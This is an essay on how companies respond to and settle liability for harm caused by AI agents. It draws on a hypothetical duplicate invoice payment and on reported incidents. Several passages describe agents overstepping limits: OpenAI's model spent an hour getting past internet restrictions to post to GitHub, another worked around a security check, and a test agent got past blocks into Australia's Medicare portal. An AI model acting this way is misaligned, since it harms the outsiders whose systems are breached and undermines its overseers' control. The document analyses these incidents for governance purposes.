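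Andon Labs has since had an agent run a real shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna, another agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a $7,500-a-month lease in San Francisco. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". An employee, Kaia Rivera, said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

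A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona is not making a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the agent cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

The losses prove little about Luna's performance, because new shops often lose money, four months' rent in San Francisco comes to $30,000, and nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna's decisions are better evidence. Granting a request for leave is easy, but Luna's job was to notice that granting one of them would close the shop.

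The invoice agent has a similar gap. It reads, matches, checks and prepares, but the clerk who used to do this also phoned suppliers about changed bank details and remembered which of them had sent a false invoice two years ago. Before the company moves her to other work, it should list everything she did, mark what the agent now does and assign each remaining task to a named person.

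## Responding when an agent causes harm and settling who is liable

No set of checks stops every bad payment, so a company also needs a plan for when one gets through. Suppose a supplier emails the company an invoice for $9,000 and, hearing nothing, sends it again a week later as a scan. The agent misreads one character of the invoice number on the scan and treats the scan as a new bill. The purchase order covers a year of office cleaning, so it has enough money left for both invoices. The agent prepares both payments and the clerk releases them. Three weeks later, a colleague notices the duplicate while rechecking a sample of paid invoices.

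If a clerk had caused this harm alone, her manager would ask for her side of the story and perhaps warn her. In a serious case, the company might suspend her on full pay while it investigated, because it owes her a fair process. It doesn't owe the agent that process, so it can stop the agent on mere suspicion. But a warning wouldn't change how the agent reads the next scan, so people have to do all the correcting. They need to stop the agent, withdraw its access, save the evidence, find out who authorized what, tell the people affected and decide whether the agent comes back, roughly in that order.

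### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

The company should stop every copy of the agent, since copies share the fault. It also has to hold the agent's unfinished work, because drafts in the clerk's queue and payments scheduled for that night's bank run will go out even after the agent has stopped. Somebody then has to process urgent invoices by hand, which will be the hardest step for a company that has moved all its clerks to other work.

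The company should withdraw the agent's access as well as stop it, because a stopped agent can start again and another program might still hold its credentials. For the invoice agent, this means disabling its accounts in both the directory and Workday. The company should not delete the accounts, since an investigator will need to match their identifiers with the logs.

Stopping an agent doesn't recall what it has already sent out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal case in which a model built to work alone for very long periods was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, where OpenAI's staff would see them, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit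 through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

Nobody was hurt, and the contest arguably benefited. If the same events had involved a customer list, the result would have been a disaster, and closing the page quickly would have helped as little as it did here.

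The next step is to save the evidence before anyone repairs the agent. A developer who hears about the duplicate payment will want to correct the instructions at once, and may overwrite the version that caused it. The company should copy the instructions, the model's name and version, anything the agent keeps in memory, the supplier list it used and its log of each check.

An investigator can ask an agent to explain itself, as she would an employee, but an answer the agent writes three weeks later is new text and may have little to do with what happened. The text the agent wrote while working is much better evidence. In a second incident OpenAI describes, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. In both its comments to the user and its recorded reasoning, the model stated that it was working around a security check, so OpenAI could learn its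 purpose from the record.

Deciding how long to keep these records is hard because companies often discover harm late. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach described below, and did so only by searching old runs. A company that relied on Workday's 30-day reports would have had no records left to search by then.

#### Who authorized what

In the GitHub case, an employee had authorized a post to Slack, but nobody had authorized a post to GitHub. The agent had only read a text that invited one. Investigators should distinguish permission from invitation, because office agents read invitations all day, such as a supplier's email saying "please use our new bank account."

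For the duplicate payment, the investigator needs to know who made each of several decisions, and when. Someone chose to detect duplicates by invoice number alone, when comparing the supplier, amount and period of service would have caught this one. Someone approved the last change to the agent's instructions. The head of accounts payable decided how many drafts one clerk would review, and the clerk released the second payment. The investigation may find that nobody made the first decision and that the developer kept a default setting. That finding still identifies what a person did, which makes it more useful than concluding that the agent made an error.

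The clerk and the developer, unlike the agent, are entitled to a fair hearing. If the company begins by opening a disciplinary file on the clerk, she has a strong reason not to mention the other doubtful payments she remembers.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and who could act

On 24 September 2026, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. He believed at that stage that it had accessed no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). On 23 November, a minister tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament, and these make it one of the best-documented cases of an agent harming an outsider. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*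 sets them out day by day.

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicines. When one government body refused to give it non-public data, the agent turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which Services Australia runs, and took both public and non-public files. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them.

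The table follows what happened next, in Australian time.

| Period | Who knew | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August (54 days) | Nobody | OpenAI, which had the records of the run; Services Australia, which ran the portal | Nothing, until OpenAI reviewed billions of old runs |
| 12 August to 10 September (29 days) | OpenAI | OpenAI could warn the agency; only the agency could close the portal | OpenAI investigated |
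| 10 to 11 September (about 36 hours) | OpenAI | Services Australia, once it read its email | OpenAI's warning sat in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 to 15 September (4 days) | Services Australia's security staff | The same staff and their executives | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 15 to 19 September (4 days) | Security agencies, then ministers | Ministers | The responsible minister's office informed the Prime Minister's office |

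The portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't notice the breach for 54 days, then waited another 29 because it wanted to finish investigating. During those 29 days, OpenAI alone knew about the hole, and only another organization could close it. OpenAI's use of a public mailbox, which particularly angered Albanese, was a poor choice but added only a day and a half.

OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A careful company would do the same with an accusation against an employee, whom it shouldn't name to outsiders on incomplete evidence. An agent has no reputation to protect, so that reason for waiting doesn't apply. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came to much the same view, telling a parliamentary inquiry in October that the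 company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Services Australia also has to explain its part in the incident. The agency never detected the intrusion itself, and Kwon agreed that it might not have learned of it without OpenAI's email. Its security staff took the portal offline four days after reading the warning, and two of those days were a weekend. They also rated the incident as low impact, which was probably right about the data and may explain why they took that long. Albanese told reporters that the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Nobody had planned to tell Australia's AI Safety Institute until an adviser in the minister's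 office pointed out that people would ask when it had found out.

#### Who answered for it

Albanese took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kwon flew from the United States to tell the inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough", and OpenAI apologized publicly. OpenAI therefore answered for its agent at a senior level, in the sense of explaining the outcome.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's report, states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't establish that the act was legal. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken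 the law. When journalists asked Albanese in November, he didn't answer directly.

OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring it. In September, OpenAI had complained that the industry lacked a clear standard for such reports, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

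After the Medicare breach, the Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalize AI companies that don't quickly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Ministers will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model which does harm, if they took no reasonable steps to stop it. Because that offence is aimed at developers, it apparently wouldn't cover a cleaning firm whose purchased agent got into a government portal it wasn't meant to access.

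Later findings suggest that the Medicare case was one of many. When Albanese announced it, Marles described the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites as entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. It had also notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. More encouragingly, OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, which Kwon said had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorized access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

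#### Telling people about a smaller incident

The hypothetical company can copy the 48 hours without the $500,000. As soon as it confirms the duplicate payment, it should ask the supplier for the money back, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent paid twice or how many other suppliers the agent overpaid. It can send a second message when it knows more. It needs to tell the finance director the same day, and should also tell the vendor if the vendor's software may be at fault, because other customers may have the same problem.

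The law sometimes sets a deadline for reporting an incident. If the agent had emailed a sole trader's bank details to the wrong supplier, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would give the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The regulation lets a company send the details in stages, so the company would have to report on time even if it was still investigating.

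An ordinary company may also, like Services Australia, receive an email from a stranger whose agent has been in its systems. It should check now who reads its security inbox and what happens to a message that arrives on a Friday afternoon.

### Deciding whether the agent comes back

If a company switches an agent back on unchanged after it misreads a scan, the agent will misread the next scan of the same kind in the same way. The company can't trust it to be more careful, as employers partly do when they reinstate a suspended employee.

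OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after the GitHub post and similar incidents, and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, having found that its models became worse at this as sessions went on.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole session, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the work and alert the user.
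- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

The monitor has to follow the whole session because steps that look acceptable individually can together produce a result nobody would have approved. For example, an invoice agent could split a $9,000 bill into three payments, each permitted because it is under the $5,000 approval limit.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored access to a limited group.

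This is a good procedure, and few companies publish so much about an embarrassment. But OpenAI assessed its own work, gave no catch rate, and was lenient in what it counted as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since the model's return. A month before that statement, another of OpenAI's test agents had broken into the Medicare portal, and the company didn't find out until three weeks after the statement. That agent may have been a different model under different safeguards, so the break-in doesn't necessarily contradict what OpenAI wrote, but how much such a statement shows depends heavily on where the company has looked.

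The hypothetical company can run a smaller version of this. It adds a rule that compares supplier, amount and service period, then replays every invoice the agent has handled since the fault began. The replay tests the repair and finds the other duplicates. If the agent passes, it could return first for suppliers who send one invoice per order, while a person handles scans for a month. The head of accounts payable should sign the decision to bring it back. Switching an agent on is quick and free, so if no signature is required, somebody will probably do it at the end of a busy month because the backlog is growing.

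Sometimes retiring the agent is better than repairing it. A company should consider this when it can't reproduce the fault, because it then can't tell whether a repair has worked.

### The label moves no liability to the agent

An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person in any of the legal systems discussed here, even if the org chart lists it as an "accounts payable associate". It can't enter into an employment contract, own money or be sued.

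An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not apply to an AI agent's actions because it requires a person who committed the wrong, and software is not a person. A claimant therefore has to show either that the company itself was careless or that what the software did counts as the company's own act.

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

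In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. But under the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, customers couldn't claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

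The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided the case in February 2024. It said Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

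People cite the case far more often than its size warrants. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here. But the reasoning extends easily to agents. If a company is answerable for what its software tells a customer, there seems to be little reason to hold it less answerable when the software's actions affect that customer.

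#### Mobley v. Workday

Moffatt's claim was against the company that used the software, whereas Derek Mobley sued a software vendor, Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He claims that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was neither his employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it acted as the employers' agent to proceed. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and refers to Workday, not its software. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject. A company that merely sold employers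 a spreadsheet would not have that role, even if they used it to sort applicants.

In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The two rulings let Mobley try to prove that Workday's tools discriminated, but neither decided whether they did. The reasoning that let the case proceed matters to other vendors. The more of a human job a vendor's product takes over, the stronger the argument that the vendor shares the employer's legal duties, and advertising the product as a "digital recruiter" supports that argument.

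Mobley chose to sue the vendor, but the ruling doesn't release employers from liability for rejecting people unlawfully through software.

#### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute bars defendants from blaming the software itself, but it doesn't make them automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove her case, and a defendant can still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In a California court, a company can therefore blame its vendor, and the vendor can blame the company for ignoring the manual.

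### Whether an agent can bind the company

If the invoice agent answers a supplier's email from the company's address and agrees to pay 5% more for faster delivery, the company may well owe the extra 5%, even if nobody at the company saw the message.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if no person was aware of its actions or reviewed them. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but their definition of an "electronic agent" covers any program that acts or responds without review by an individual. A company therefore can't avoid a contract just because no person reviewed what its AI agent did.

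The remaining question is whether the program had authority to make this promise. The company may have told it never to discuss prices, but the supplier doesn't know that. When human staff exceed their authority, courts apply the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a company if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the person could make the deal. Strictly, software is a tool and not a legal agent, so a court might bind the company on another basis, such as treating the message as the company's own. The supplier's reasonable belief would probably matter either way.

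Presenting an agent as an employee has a legal effect that works against the company. An email signed "Heather, Senior Accounts Payable Associate" makes it more reasonable to believe that the sender can settle payment terms than one signed "Automated invoice system. It cannot agree to changes in price or terms." Relying on a promise to buy a new warehouse would be unreasonable under either signature.

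The best-known court decision on mistakes by trading software is Quoine v. B2C2, decided in Singapore in 2020. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The Court of Appeal held that it had no right to, because the people who programmed the systems held no relevant mistaken belief. But those programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges could ask what the programmer had expected. The person who wrote the invoice agent's instructions probably had no expectation about a 5% surcharge, and courts have yet to settle whose knowledge counts in such a case.

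Companies can avoid most problems with promises an agent makes by email if they only let it acknowledge receipt, ask for a missing order number or report a payment date.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legislating on who supervises an agent. Article 26 applies to deployers, meaning organizations that use an AI system under their own authority, when the Act classes the system as high-risk. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they find a serious risk, suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

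Under this text, the duty falls on the organization, which can't meet it just by putting someone's name on an org chart. An agent manager who can't switch her agent off lacks authority, and a clerk with 72 seconds for each invoice arguably lacks support. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching this duty. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies.

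These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through its "Digital Omnibus", which came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and systems that monitor and evaluate workers, but not paying suppliers. If the company let an AI system score the clerk on how many bad drafts she catches, and used the scores in her appraisal, that system could well be high-risk. A company planning how to manage its AI agents should therefore look first at any AI it uses to evaluate employees.

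### Dividing the cost of an invoice paid twice

In the cases above, somebody outside the company was harmed. The duplicate payment mainly harms the company that made it, so AB 316 and Moffatt are mostly irrelevant. The company needs to know whether it can get its $9,000 back, and from whom.

When an agent pays a supplier by mistake, the company can first seek the money from the supplier. Common-law courts have long let people recover money they paid by mistake, even if they were careless. In Kelly v. Solari, an English case from 1841, an insurer paid out on a life policy because its directors had forgotten that it had lapsed. The court held that carelessness alone didn't bar the insurer from recovering the money. The company therefore doesn't have to show that its agent was reliable. Most suppliers will refund the money or set it against the next bill, so the company loses only a few hours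 of somebody's time.

A payment to the wrong bank account is worse because the company still owes the real supplier. It has to pay again and try to recover the first payment from a stranger, who may be a criminal. The two errors look alike in an error-rate report but can differ in cost by thousands of dollars.

Now suppose the supplier has gone bankrupt and the $9,000 is lost. The loss falls on the firm unless it can pass it on.

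#### The vendor

What the vendor owes depends mostly on the contract. Suppose an agent misses a scanned duplicate invoice and a clerk releases the $9,000 payment. The company bought the agent for $30,000 a year, under terms that limit the vendor's liability to one year's fees and require the customer to review the agent's output. Such caps are common in business software. The $9,000 is well under the cap, so the difficulty is showing that the vendor broke a promise. If the contract says the agent detects duplicate invoices, including scans, the company has a decent claim. If it promises only to provide the software with reasonable skill, the vendor will answer that no such system is perfect and that the clerk released the payment.

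The cap matters when the fault repeats, as agent faults do. Sixty unrecoverable duplicates of $9,000 each would cost $540,000, and the company could recover at most $30,000, or less than 6% of the loss.

If the company built the agent itself on a vendor's platform, its claim is even weaker, because it bought only the use of a platform and a model, and its own developer decided how the agent would detect duplicates.

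A buyer can improve this position before signing by asking for a specific promise about duplicates, a higher liability cap for payment errors, notice of every model change, and a fixed deadline for the vendor to report incidents at other customers. A large bank will get more of these terms than a firm with one invoice agent. A small firm may do better to ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers a payment that software prepared by mistake and an employee approved in good faith.

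#### The approving manager

The head of accounts payable approved the agent and sponsors it, but she is unlikely to owe anyone money. She has no contract with the supplier, and nobody outside the firm has lost anything.

Whether her employer could make her pay depends on the jurisdiction. Under a 1957 House of Lords decision, an English employer can sue an employee for a loss she caused by negligence, but employers almost never do. German courts base an employee's share of the loss on her degree of fault, so she pays nothing for slight carelessness. California generally bars employers from deducting the cost of an ordinary mistake from wages. All three treat dishonesty differently from carelessness. The same protections cover the clerk, who is the person most likely to need them.

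The manager's responsibility is therefore mainly a matter of accountability inside the firm, and it should follow the cause:

| Cause of the duplicate | What the vendor owes | Who explains it inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to catch a kind of duplicate that the contract promised it would | Damages up to the cap | The head of accounts payable, if she never tested it |
| The developer changed the duplicate check without telling anyone | Nothing | The developer and the head of IT |
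| The head of accounts payable knew about the fault and kept the agent running to avoid a backlog | Probably nothing | The head of accounts payable |
| The screen warned of a duplicate, and the clerk released it anyway | Probably nothing | The clerk, or the head of accounts payable if the workload left no time to read warnings |

In every row, the firm bears any loss it can't recover. Managers may feel that the agent was responsible, which is the accountability wedge again, but legal liability still falls on a person or organization. The law doesn't settle which of the firm's own people should have acted differently. The firm has to decide that itself, which is much easier if it wrote down each person's responsibilities before the loss occurred.
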